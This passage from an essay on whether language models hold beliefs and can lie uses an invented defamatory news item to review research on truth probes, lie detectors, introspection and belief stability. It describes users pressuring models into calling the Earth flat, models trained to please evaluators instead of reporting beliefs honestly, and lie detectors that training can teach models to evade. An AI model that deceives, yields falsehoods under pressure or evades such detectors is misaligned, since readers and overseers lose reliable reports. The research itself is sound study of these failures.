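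Camila Hernandez Flowerman, a philosopher at Bentley University, sorts theories of belief by how much weight they give this standard. Some deny that belief has any norms. Others accept a norm, but only as a trivial part of the concept of belief. The strongest theories treat it as a real demand on believers. She argues that language models, given their structure, can't have beliefs or intentions on either of the views that accept a norm. Someone who thinks that models have beliefs would then have to deny that belief has norms at all, which is a fairly serious drawback.

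Hofweber and colleagues think the objection works against models that have only been through pretraining, but perhaps not against the ones that people actually use. Their reply resembles Millière and Buckner's point about error: if human raters reward truthful answers, being truthful can become part of what a chatbot's internal states are for. A camera could have a similar effect by making the model's states responsive to what is in front of it. So could training text that the developers had chosen because it was true. (Text that merely happened to be true wouldn't be enough, because the argument concerns what the states are for.)

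Training a model partly for goals other than truth doesn't seem to rule out its having beliefs, although it does give us less reason to trust them. One worry is that raters reward what they think is true, even when it's false. Hofweber and colleagues raise this worry themselves, and point out that a similar one applies to our senses, which show us only how things appear. And if developers tune a model to tests that reward guessing, its states function partly to track the truth and partly to pass the test. But evolution presumably shaped human beliefs for survival as well as for truth, and we don't conclude that people have no beliefs.

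### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

Interpretationists would decide whether a model has beliefs by how well attributing beliefs to it predicts what it does. Until recently, people debating this relied largely on examples. Smolin and Wilder (2026) studied the question experimentally in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

Smolin, an economist, and Wilder, a computer scientist, gave nine models problems in which something was unknown and the answer was yes or no. They used 500 cases in each of three areas:

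- In the medical cases, the model read a real patient's profile, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
- In the social cases, it read the transcript of an unfinished game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The unknown was whether a particular player was one.
- In the scientific cases, it read a description of a survey experiment and had to judge which of two groups would score higher.

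For every case, the researchers used 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the unknown was, with the answer given as a number, one of five ranges, or a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these left the model to use its own judgement, and the rest described the stakes. For example, the researchers might tell the model to screen the patient if the chance of disease was at least one in three, tell it that missing a sick patient was twice as bad as screening a healthy one, or offer it a bet that won two points if the patient was sick and lost one if not. A rational agent would treat these three prompts alike. With a degree of belief *z*, the bet gains 2*z* and loses 1 − *z* on average, so it is worth taking when *z* is above one third.

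If a model has a coherent belief about a patient, then a single number, its degree of belief, should be enough to predict all its answers about that patient. Smolin and Wilder estimated this hidden number *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict others that they had held back. For decisions with a stated threshold τ, they used the formula

$$\operatorname{logit} P = \alpha + \beta\,[\operatorname{logit} z - \operatorname{logit} \tau]$$

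where *P* is the chance that the model acts, and logit *x* is the logarithm of the odds, *x*/(1 − *x*). The number α measures a general leaning towards acting or not acting. The number β measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief, and when it is very large the model acts almost whenever *z* is above the threshold and almost never when it is below.

Suppose the decision is whether to publish the Reyes item, *z* is the model's degree of belief that the town has suspended her, and the outlet has set a threshold of one third. For simplicity, let α = 0 and β = 1. If *z* is 0.8, the odds that she has been suspended are 4 to 1 by the model's estimate. The threshold odds are 1 to 2, so the odds of publishing are 4 ÷ ½ = 8, and *P* = 8/9, or about 0.89. If *z* is 0.2, the odds of publishing are ¼ ÷ ½ = ½, and *P* is about 0.33. The table adds two variations.

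| Degree of belief *z* | Threshold τ | β | Chance of publishing *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 1/3 | 3 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.17 |

When a model with β = 1 thinks a story is probably false, it still publishes it a third of the time, so its beliefs only loosely determine what it does. With β = 3, it publishes such a story much less often. In the last row, the model is as confident as in the first but rarely publishes, because the outlet has asked for near certainty. An accusation could therefore appear on the site because the model was too confident or because the outlet's instructions were too lax, and we couldn't tell which from the story alone.

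For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases with different answers in the right order 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Their decisions still tended to follow the hidden number, but less closely than those of the strong models, which came closer to acting on a fixed threshold.

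Predictions for the strongest models also held up in conditions that weren't used to fit the formula. Smolin and Wilder fitted it to two of the three areas, or to two of the three ways of describing the stakes, and then predicted decisions in the third. For the strongest models, the predictions ranked the decisions almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60–80% of the variation. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions.

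Weaker models were less consistent when the same decision was worded differently. For example, they often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent choice that didn't mention betting. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. When the best models were simply asked for a probability, that single answer had more than 90% of the predictive performance of all their other answers combined.

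Hofweber and colleagues had suggested an even simpler measure. They take the chance that a model says yes when asked whether something is true, and divide it by the chance that it says either yes or no. If it would say yes 60% of the time, say no 20% of the time and give neither answer the rest of the time, its degree of belief is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. They admit that this wouldn't work for a model that can lie, since its answers might not reveal what it believes. Smolin and Wilder's method also relies on the model's answers. It would be harder to fool, because the model would have to lie consistently across many decisions, but a model that did so would appear to believe the lie.

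Smolin and Wilder tested only single decisions about yes-or-no unknowns, and they say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. A hospital calculator might turn a patient's profile into a probability of kidney disease and then apply whatever threshold the doctor types in. It would pass the medical part of the test perfectly, but hardly anyone would say it believes that the patient is ill. In his essay *Do LLMs have beliefs*, Wilder agrees that being predictable isn't enough, and says that the predictions must come from treating the system as roughly rational. That doesn't exclude the calculator either. It seems more important that the same language models could also judge suspects in Werewolf and forecast experiments, and that they worked out from ordinary language what each decision depended on.

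How much this proves depends on what a degree of belief is. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) contrasts behaviourists with mentalists, who think degrees of belief are real psychological states that cause behaviour. It concludes that it is somewhat plausible that models have such states, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Smolin and Wilder's results should satisfy most behaviourists, at least for the strongest models and for problems of this kind. A mentalist would still want to find *z* inside the model.

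In these problems, the model reads a file about a person and judges whether something is true of them. The outlet's model had roughly the same task with Reyes, but in this experiment nobody was trying to change the model's judgment.

### Arguing a model out of the truth

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to answer that question. A core belief is one that so much else depends on that we keep it even when we can't answer an argument against it. For example, most people who lose a debate with a clever flat-earther still think the Earth is round.

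The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026 on five false claims: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, and that 2 + 2 = 5. Each model first rejected the claim, then faced as many as 20 turns of pressure that included no evidence for it. Some messages appealed to friendship or trust. Others told the model that it only repeated patterns in its training data and so couldn't know anything, used its earlier concessions against it, or criticized the way it argued.

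The researchers found some way to make every model they tested give in. All eight older models did so, typically within three to eight turns, and appeals to the relationship were enough. When a researcher asked DeepSeek Reasoner to be vulnerable and take a risk "just between us", it answered that the Earth was flat. Newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 often recognized such appeals but did worse against philosophical arguments. A model would concede that it couldn't check its own reasoning without relying on that reasoning, then that it had no grounds for rejecting any particular claim, and finally that it couldn't reject the claim under discussion.

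Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models didn't treat even elementary arithmetic as settled. The models kept a claim while they could rebut the arguments against it and withdrew it when they couldn't. The models that gave way could instead have admitted that they had no answer to the argument and kept the belief anyway.

The study shows that these failures happen, but not how often. The researchers ran each conversation five times and counted a failure if the model gave way in any run, so a model that gave way once was counted the same as one that gave way every time. Declining to say whether the Earth is round counted as much as saying it is flat. The researchers also didn't test the same script on people, some of whom might also have given way by turn 20.

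By Schwitzgebel's standard, this still counts against the models having beliefs*, because a belief* should be stable unless new evidence appears, and none did. But the results don't show that the models had no beliefs to begin with. Developers train chatbots to be agreeable, and the models may have gone along with the user while continuing to represent the Earth as round. The researchers told the models not to merely play along and left out answers that were openly hypothetical, but they accept that a model could have been pretending without saying so. The difference matters for honesty, because a model that called the Earth flat was contradicting its own belief only if it had a stable view that the Earth is round and kept it. We can't tell from the transcripts whether that happened, but evidence from inside the models might show it.

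It may be better to ask how stable a belief is than whether it is core. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) imagine a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is as strong as its belief about Paris, but less stable. They consider the other statements the model doesn't reject, and measure a belief's stability as the share of those statements that the model can take as given without giving up the belief.

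They estimated this from the internal activity of 12 open models released between February 2024 and March 2025. Beliefs about where cities are had a typical stability of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for beliefs about what medicines treat. The researchers then paired beliefs that a model held about equally strongly and challenged it on both. On average, the model's confidence changed more on the less stable belief in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. In 24 of the 36, however, the margin of error included no difference, so stability may be only a rough guide to how a model will behave when challenged. A stable belief can also be false, as it would have been if the outlet's system had kept treating the Reyes story as true after reading the neighbouring town's minutes.

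A newsroom needs a system that changes its position in response to evidence but not pressure. Judging by the results so far, models are much better at this than they were in 2025, but a determined person could still pressure them into changing position. This matters most for outlets whose agents read their own email, because Reyes could write to correct a false story, but a company could also try to argue the agents out of a true one.

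### Who would hold the belief?

So far "the model" has meant several things. It can mean the trained model, a fixed set of numbers that a developer produces once and that may run in many conversations at the same time. It can mean one running instance, which is the trained model together with the text it is processing. Or it can mean a persona, a character that the model plays, including the helpful assistant that most people meet by default.

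The trained model is unlikely to hold beliefs about recent news. It may well have beliefs about Paris, but its training ended before anyone wrote about Reyes's suspension. If anything believed that the town had suspended Reyes, it was the instance that read the grouped documents.

Smolin and Wilder tested how much instances of the same model differ. They gave 30 cases from each area to two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and had each model reason about every case five separate times without settling on a probability. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from which piece of reasoning it had started from. Answers given after one piece of reasoning helped predict the model's decisions after another, but usually less well than answers given after the same piece. So instances of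 one model have a lot in common, but two of them could read the same file on Reyes and come to different views of her.

This fits Chalmers's view that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than to the trained model or the hardware. Goldstein and Levinstein think questions about representation mainly concern the trained model, while questions about action mainly concern the chatbot that developers build on top of it.

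Personas complicate this. Suppose the outlet tells one instance to write as an excitable local columnist and another to write as a cautious court reporter, and only the columnist treats the suspension as a fact. Wilder asks whether we should think of the model as a platform that simulates several agents, each with its own beliefs, or as a single agent with beliefs of its own that plays every character. If the model is a platform, the columnist and the reporter disagree. If it is a single agent, either its beliefs are inconsistent or at least one character is saying something the agent doesn't believe. Actors and fiction writers do the latter without lying, but readers of local news haven't agreed to read fiction.

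For most automated news, the running instance seems the best candidate for holding any beliefs, because it brings together the evidence about the story. But the Reyes item went through several stages. The program that grouped the documents may have been too simple to have beliefs on almost any account. The instance that wrote the draft could have believed that Reyes had been suspended, because it received the documents as a single story. The instance that checked the draft confirmed only that a link opened and a name appeared, and may have had no view about Reyes. The drafting instance stopped running once the software had collected its text, so the outlet could not question it when she complained. The outlet could give a new instance the same documents and ask what it made of them, but the new instance might come to a different view.

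## Can anyone show that the system knew an item was false?

Suppose Ana Reyes's lawyer wants to prove that the outlet's system knew the town hadn't suspended her. What a publisher knew can matter a great deal in a defamation case such as *Starbuck v. Google*, an American lawsuit over allegedly false statements that Google's AI systems generated about a political activist. If a human reporter had written the item, the lawyer could ask for the reporter's notes and question the reporter under oath. For a language model, the nearest equivalents are its activations (the numbers it computes as it reads and writes) and its own answers about what it did.

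The instance that drafted the item has stopped running, but an investigator may be able to recreate its internal state, which nobody can do with a reporter's brain. Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that after training, a standard language model's internal state depends only on the text it has processed so far. An investigator with a copy of the model and a record of everything it read and wrote could run the same text through it again and recover almost the same activations.

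### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a simple classifier, separate from the language model, that is meant to detect from the model's activations whether the model takes a statement to be true. To train one, researchers collect statements they already know to be true or false, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary" (Friedman and Duede, 2026, *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*). They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one of its layers, the successive stages of its computation. They then train the probe to separate the activations labelled "true" from those labelled "false", without giving it the statements themselves, and test it on activations from new statements.

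One simple method is to average the recordings for each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, and a new recording's score measures how far it lies along it. Real recordings contain thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. If true statements average (3, 1) and false ones average (1, 2), the difference is (2, −1), so the probe doubles the first number and subtracts the second. The true average scores 5 and the false average scores 0, so the midpoint is 2.5. If the sentence about Reyes's suspension produces (1.5, 1.5), it scores 1.5, which is below the midpoint, so the probe classes it as false.

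This would be evidence that the model knew the item was false only if the probe detected what the model takes to be true. The probe might instead be detecting something that correlated with truth in the statements used to train it.

That happened with one of the first truth probes. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported that their probes sorted true statements from false ones with high accuracy. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann noticed that the test statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negations, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on some negated sentences.

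Herrmann and Levinstein's later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), explains why more data might not fix this. Researchers can only train a probe on settled facts, which have a lot in common besides being true. For instance, they are easy to check online, and most Westerners believe them. A probe that detected either of these properties instead of truth would do just as well in testing, but it could go wrong on local news, where a claim may be true even though hardly anyone has written about it.

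Max Tegmark and Samuel Marks changed the activations as well as reading them. They asked a model whether a statement was true, shifted its activations along the supposed truth direction, and checked whether its answer got worse. If it did, the model had probably been using that direction. But they found that the direction could differ between positive and negative statements about the same cities. Lennart Bürger and his colleagues later found two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that depends on whether the statement contains a negation.

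### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal representation should meet before we call it a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about facts the model should have learned. Coherence means that it respects logic and doesn't depend on wording. If it marks "Paris is in France and Proust was French" as true, it should also mark "Proust was French and Paris is in France" as true. Uniformity means that the model represents truth the same way across subjects, so a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about plants.

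The fourth standard, use, means that the model relies on the representation when it generates text. Suppose a model represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true and recommends an umbrella rather than a newspaper to someone going out in the rain. If researchers push the representation towards falsehood and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the representation. For the Reyes item, this standard distinguishes a model that merely carried the information that the article was about another town from one that relied on it.

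In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four standards. They trained probes on the main stream of activations that runs through a model and on individual attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that held across subjects, which supports uniformity, but coherence was only moderate.

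Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts. That seems fair as a claim about models in general, but their moderate coherence is a problem for anyone investigating a single sentence. If the probe reads high for both "the town has suspended Reyes" and "Reyes is still the treasurer", an investigator can't tell which the model believed.

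### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede think that even a representation that met all four standards might not be a belief. People sometimes accept a claim without believing it, meaning they treat it as good enough to act on. A reporter on deadline might accept a press release as accurate and write the story from it. Like belief, acceptance guides behaviour, covers many subjects and has to be fairly consistent, so researchers using a probe could easily mistake it for belief.

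Philosophers usually distinguish belief from acceptance by looking at how someone behaves in different situations. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same when the practical stakes change, whereas acceptance depends on the stakes. An investigator could give the outlet's model the same documents several times and vary only the consequences of a mistake. If its answer was that the town had suspended Reyes when a mistake meant printing a correction, but that the town had not suspended him when a mistake meant a lawsuit, the model was probably only accepting the claim. Smolin and Wilder varied the stakes in roughly this way, and a single degree of belief still predicted the strongest models' decisions well, which is evidence for belief rather than acceptance.

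Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should start with behaviour across many kinds of conversation and use internal evidence to help explain it. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody would work out that birds can fly by studying an ostrich feather on its own. This is good advice, but behaviour can't expose a model that lies consistently, which is when a reliable probe would be most useful.

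### Lie detectors and flat-earthers

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (September 2026) tested whether probes still work when a model is playing a character. They gave three models 15 personas who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. For each question, a model answered once as its usual assistant and once as the persona. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the three models, judged all the answers, and one of the researchers then checked those that passed, leaving 8,916 responses.

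The researchers had to decide whose beliefs count, since a flat-earther who says the Earth is flat is being sincere. They chose the model's "default belief", the position its helpful assistant persona takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie. To find it, they asked the assistant each question five times and dropped the questions it got wrong. Any answer that contradicted the default belief counted as a lie, even if it suited the persona the model was playing. They chose this approach for safety reasons, because a falsehood can harm a reader whatever character produced it. This definition of lying is much broader than the traditional one, which requires an intention to make somebody believe the falsehood.

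They tested eight probes from earlier research, along with a version of one of them that they had adapted for chat. At first, most did well. But each true answer came with the assistant's instructions and each false one with a persona's, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the instructions. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same persona instructions. They also built three tests in which truth ran against something that usually goes with it:

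- In the likelihood test, earlier examples rewarded wrong answers, which made a wrong answer the more probable one.
- In the persona belief test, the model played someone with a false private belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- In the compliance test, only the wrong answer followed the formatting instructions. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gave either "(13)" or "[11]".

The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each score is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen answer that fits the default belief above one that contradicts it. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that gets everything backwards scores 0.

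| What the probe learned from | Separate instructions | Same persona instructions | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Paired truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
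| The researchers' new method | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three special tests. Most failed badly on compliance, which suggests that they were partly detecting whether the model had followed instructions. That would be a serious fault in an investigation of a newsroom, because the newsroom's software is always following someone's instructions.

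The new probe's training data consisted of simple facts, their negations, and questions that the model was told to answer wrongly. The last group trained it to distinguish truth from obedience, so its perfect scores on the special tests aren't surprising, as von Klinski and colleagues say. Its score of 0.976 with the persona instructions is more impressive because the training data didn't include those personas. Still, the conversations were only one turn long, and none of the models had more than 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On one of the other models, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three special tests but only 0.171 with the persona instructions, so there are probably more confounding properties that nobody has identified.

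### The same words, honest or not

The Reyes item would read the same whether the model had made a mistake or knew the item was false, so an investigator needs a probe that can distinguish the two cases when the wording is identical. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the sentence "I do not know the answer." Llama 3.3 70B had written it 78 times about questions it could answer and 112 times about questions it couldn't. Directions based on honest and deceptive role-play separated the two groups no better than random directions.

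The researchers then built another direction by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, such as those about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denial after every question, so that its wording couldn't reveal which kind of question it followed. This direction separated lies from honest denials on two of four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the last.

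*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from probes trained on a larger and more varied collection of falsehoods. These probes almost always classified the same denial as a lie when it came from one model and as honest when it came from another. The improvement suggests that poor training data explains many of the earlier failures.

A detector with a good ranking score can also raise many false alarms. When Al Zami and colleagues set six detectors to flag only 1% of honest answers, none caught half the lies on any model, and the best caught 47%. Suppose an outlet publishes 10,000 sentences written by a model, and 100 of them are lies. The best detector would catch 47 of the lies and also flag 99 of the 9,900 honest sentences, so only about a third of the flagged sentences would be lies.

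Finding no sign that the system knew an item was false doesn't prove that it didn't know, either. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a truth probe can fail even when another simple probe could still recover the truth from the same activations.

### Could developers train a model to tell us?

Showing that a system knew an item was false would be much easier if developers could train models to report their beliefs honestly, including about things the developers can't check. Researchers call the problem of training models to do this "eliciting latent knowledge". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that one broad family of training methods can't guarantee success.

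Imagine editors who train a news system by marking its answers right or wrong. An honest system gives the answer *y* that it considers most probable. Another system could learn to give whatever answer the editors would consider most probable:

$$\text{honest answer} = \arg\max_y P_{\text{system}}(y \mid \text{what the system sees})$$

$$\text{rewarded answer} = \arg\max_y P(y \mid \text{what the editors see})$$

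If the editors never make a mistake during training, a capable system gets full marks whether it has learned to answer honestly or to satisfy editors, so no one can tell from its marks which rule it has learned. The difference appears later, on a story that the editors would get wrong. Suppose the system has read the neighbouring town's minutes and thinks there is a 90% chance that Reyes is still in her job. An editor who sees only the draft and a working link thinks there is a 70% chance that the town has suspended her. An honest system would say that the town hasn't suspended her, but a system that had learned to satisfy editors would say that it has.

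The proof assumes that

- feedback depends only on the system's behaviour and follows the evaluator's best guess,
- the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, and
- the training method is indifferent between all systems that perform as well as possible in training.

It also simplifies by assuming that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that the system is never wrong about what it directly observes, and that every answer is a single best guess. Under these assumptions, training may produce a system that imitates its evaluator. A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training. Under some further technical conditions, if those mistakes are predictable enough to learn, every fully capable system will imitate the evaluator.

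The main result rules out certainty but doesn't establish how often training would produce an honest system, so "impossibility" is a strong word for it. How often that would happen depends heavily on whether the assumption of indifference holds. If saying what one believes is easier to learn than predicting what editors believe, real training might usually favour honesty, but nobody has shown that it does.

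The proof also doesn't rule out feedback based on a model's internal activity. That might help, although Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave found in 2025 that training a model with a lie detector can teach it either to be honest or to evade the detector. A probe of that activity also has a similar weakness to the editors, because it learns from labels that people supply. A probe that has learned "what people think is true" will be wrong wherever people are wrong.

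### Asking the model afterwards

If the lawyer asked the model whether it knew that the article was about another town, a "yes" would be very weak evidence that it did, as Shkolnikov's secret-number demonstration shows.

Suppose someone asks a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". Some turns later, they ask which number it chose, and it outputs "7". This doesn't show that the model had settled on 7 earlier. If they play the game many times with the software set to pick the most probable next word, every game is identical up to the final question. If they then let the software pick the final answer with some randomness, the model outputs different numbers in different games. The model was in the same internal state before each of those answers, so it can't have been storing 7 in one game and 3 in another.

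Shkolnikov tested this with ten numbered options on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The models' answers were spread across the options. When the text given to the models already stated the secret choice, they assigned that choice about 99.9% of the probability. In a separate test, both models recovered the value of the stated choice in all 160 cases. The models could therefore keep a secret choice when the text contained one.

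Explanations followed the same pattern. The software picked an option at random and added it to the conversation, and the models then explained why they had chosen it. These explanations came after the choice, so they can't have caused it. When the text already contained both a choice and a reason, the models gave that reason.

If the outlet reopened the conversation and asked why the draft cited the wrong article, the model would generate a plausible explanation from the draft, the article and the question. The explanation might be that it had noticed the mismatch and hoped nobody would check. That could be true, but the model could produce the same confession if it had noticed nothing. A note the model had written before the draft, such as "this article is about the neighbouring town", would be much better evidence, because it existed before anyone asked.

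Even a model's written reasoning can mislead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a 2023 experiment in which Miles Turpin and others gave models multiple-choice examples where the first option was always correct. The models began to favour the first option, but their written reasoning rarely mentioned the pattern.

### Can models observe themselves?

Some experiments suggest that models have a little access to their earlier states, which Shkolnikov's result doesn't rule out. In experiments at Anthropic, reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. For example, when he injected the pattern for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an intruding thought about loudness or shouting. Under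 the best conditions, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm".

Another of his experiments is closer to the Reyes case. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" earlier in the conversation, the model said it had meant the word. It seems to have checked its earlier activations to decide whether the output was its own. So a model's answer to "Did you mean to write that?" can carry some information, but researchers can also make a model say it meant a word it never chose.

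In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that such results show models observing their own internal states. They added a condition in which an odd prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to its activations by the researchers. Four open models often reported tampering anyway, so they may have been detecting only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues also re-examined tests in which models predict labels that researchers derived from the models' internal states, including one by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text did at least as well as the models, which suggests that a model could pass without observing its internal states.

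A model's answers may also fail to reflect information present in its activations. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's activations while it processed one of nine sentences, then asked it which sentence they had altered. Early in training, a probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were right 11.1% of the time, the same as guessing. By the end of pretraining, the model was right 89.6% of the time, but this fell to 37.7% when the researchers made the change at a different layer. So an answer from the outlet's model that it had not detected the mismatch would also be weak evidence.

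There may eventually be a way to tell accurate self-reports from inaccurate ones. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to make choices that reflected certain preferences, and some of the models learned to describe those preferences accurately without being trained to. In those models, the computations behind the choice and the description were more alike than in models whose descriptions were wrong. The researchers could detect this without knowing what the descriptions meant, but they have shown it only in a restricted setting. Until something similar works for news, it seems sensible to follow the rule in *Don't Ask* (2026) and not treat a self-report as a measure of an internal state unless someone has shown that it tracks the state as it was before the question.

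### What an investigator could show about Reyes

An investigator should start with the citation, because the model was given the article it cites. The outlet's logs could show that the drafting instance received the full text and that the text never mentions Reyes. The investigator could then give the same documents to fresh instances of the model, without the outlet's writing instructions, and ask each which town the article is about. If nearly all of them named the neighbouring town, that would establish a default belief in von Klinski and colleagues' sense, and the citation would contradict it.

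This would still not prove that the drafting instance had that belief when it added the link. It might have read the article correctly but ignored it, or never connected the article with the sentence it was writing. To find out, the investigator could rerun the original text and apply a probe at the point where the link appears. The probe would need to have worked on similar cases, such as news items with correct and incorrect citations, since success with capital cities is little evidence that it would work with county newspapers. The investigator could also alter the representation of which town the article was about and see whether the citation changed. If both tests gave positive results, the investigator could reasonably say that the system probably had the information and that it affected what the system wrote.

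It is harder to show that the system knew the claim about the suspension was false. The model had no knowledge of Reyes from its training, and the software had presented the two towns' documents as one story. If fresh instances given the same bundle also wrote that the town had suspended her, the most likely explanation would be an error the system had no reason to doubt. If they usually wrote that she was still in her job, the investigator would have good evidence that the documents were clear enough to get this right, but only weak evidence about what the drafting instance believed.

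An outside expert could run all of these tests if the outlet used an open model and kept complete logs. If the outlet rented a commercial model, only the developer could examine the activations, and the developer might have retired that version by the time the case reached court. Singh and colleagues, for example, couldn't repeat Lindsey's experiments directly because nobody outside Anthropic had the necessary access to the model. Without access to the activations, Reyes's lawyer would have to rely on the logs and on repeatedly questioning whatever version was still available.

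## Can a language model lie or intend to mislead?

Even if an investigator showed that the outlet's system had the right information about Ana Reyes and wrote something else, that wouldn't make the item a lie, because a liar also wants to be believed. Some philosophers think that language models can't lie, or even make honest mistakes, because both require more concern for the truth than a model has.

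### The case for calling it bullshit

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that language models are indifferent to whether what they write is true, and that their falsehoods are therefore bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. In Frankfurt's account, a liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, but a bullshitter doesn't bother. For example, a student who hasn't read a novel might fill two pages of an exam paper with remarks about its haunting sense of loss. She isn't trying to make the examiner believe anything false about the novel, and some of her remarks may be true. Frankfurt writes, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that the bullshitter always tries to deceive us about "his enterprise". The student does this by pretending to describe the novel when she is only trying to pass.

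Hicks and colleagues distinguish hard bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. They think models clearly produce at least one of the two. Soft bullshit is the safer claim because hard bullshit requires an intention to mislead, and they repeat in their *Correction* (2024) that they aren't confident chatbots have any intentions at all.

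This describes the link under the Reyes item rather well, if the model added it only because links tend to follow sentences like that one. It also implies, oddly, that the item would still have been bullshit if the model had happened to name the right treasurer, because the model would have produced it in the same way.

The theory that language models bullshit, meaning that they are indifferent to truth, fits best when a model has only learned to imitate text. Developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and reward the model for getting them right. A defender of the theory can reply that such a model has learned to pass checks, and would produce falsehoods just as readily if falsehoods passed. But we could say much the same of a student who works hard only for the marks. She may not value truth for its own sake, but truth greatly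 affects what she writes, and nobody would call her carefully worked answers bullshit. If indifference means that truth doesn't affect what a speaker says, it comes in degrees, and researchers can measure it.

### Measuring indifference to truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compare what a model claims with what it seems to believe. They ask the model a multiple-choice question about a statement and treat the probability it gives to "true" as its degree of belief, *p*. They also record whether the model claims to a user that the statement is true (*y* = 1) or false (*y* = 0). Over many statements, their Bullshit Index is

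$$BI = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the model's average beliefs in the statements it calls true and false, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements it calls true. The number *r* is the correlation between belief and claim. In this invented example, three speakers have the same beliefs about four statements.

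| | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.1 | *r* | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere speaker | "true" | "true" | "false" | "false" | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Consistent liar | "false" | "false" | "true" | "true" | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Bullshitter | "true" | "false" | "false" | "true" | 0 | 1 |

The liar scores as low as the sincere speaker, as Frankfurt would want, because both pay close attention to what they believe.

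Liang and colleagues used the index on small Llama models before and after training them to please users. The models played a shopping assistant helping a customer who wanted a certain feature. The researchers told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature, told it that the product lacked the feature, or didn't say. The table shows how often one of the models, Llama 3 8B, claimed that the product had the feature.

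| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
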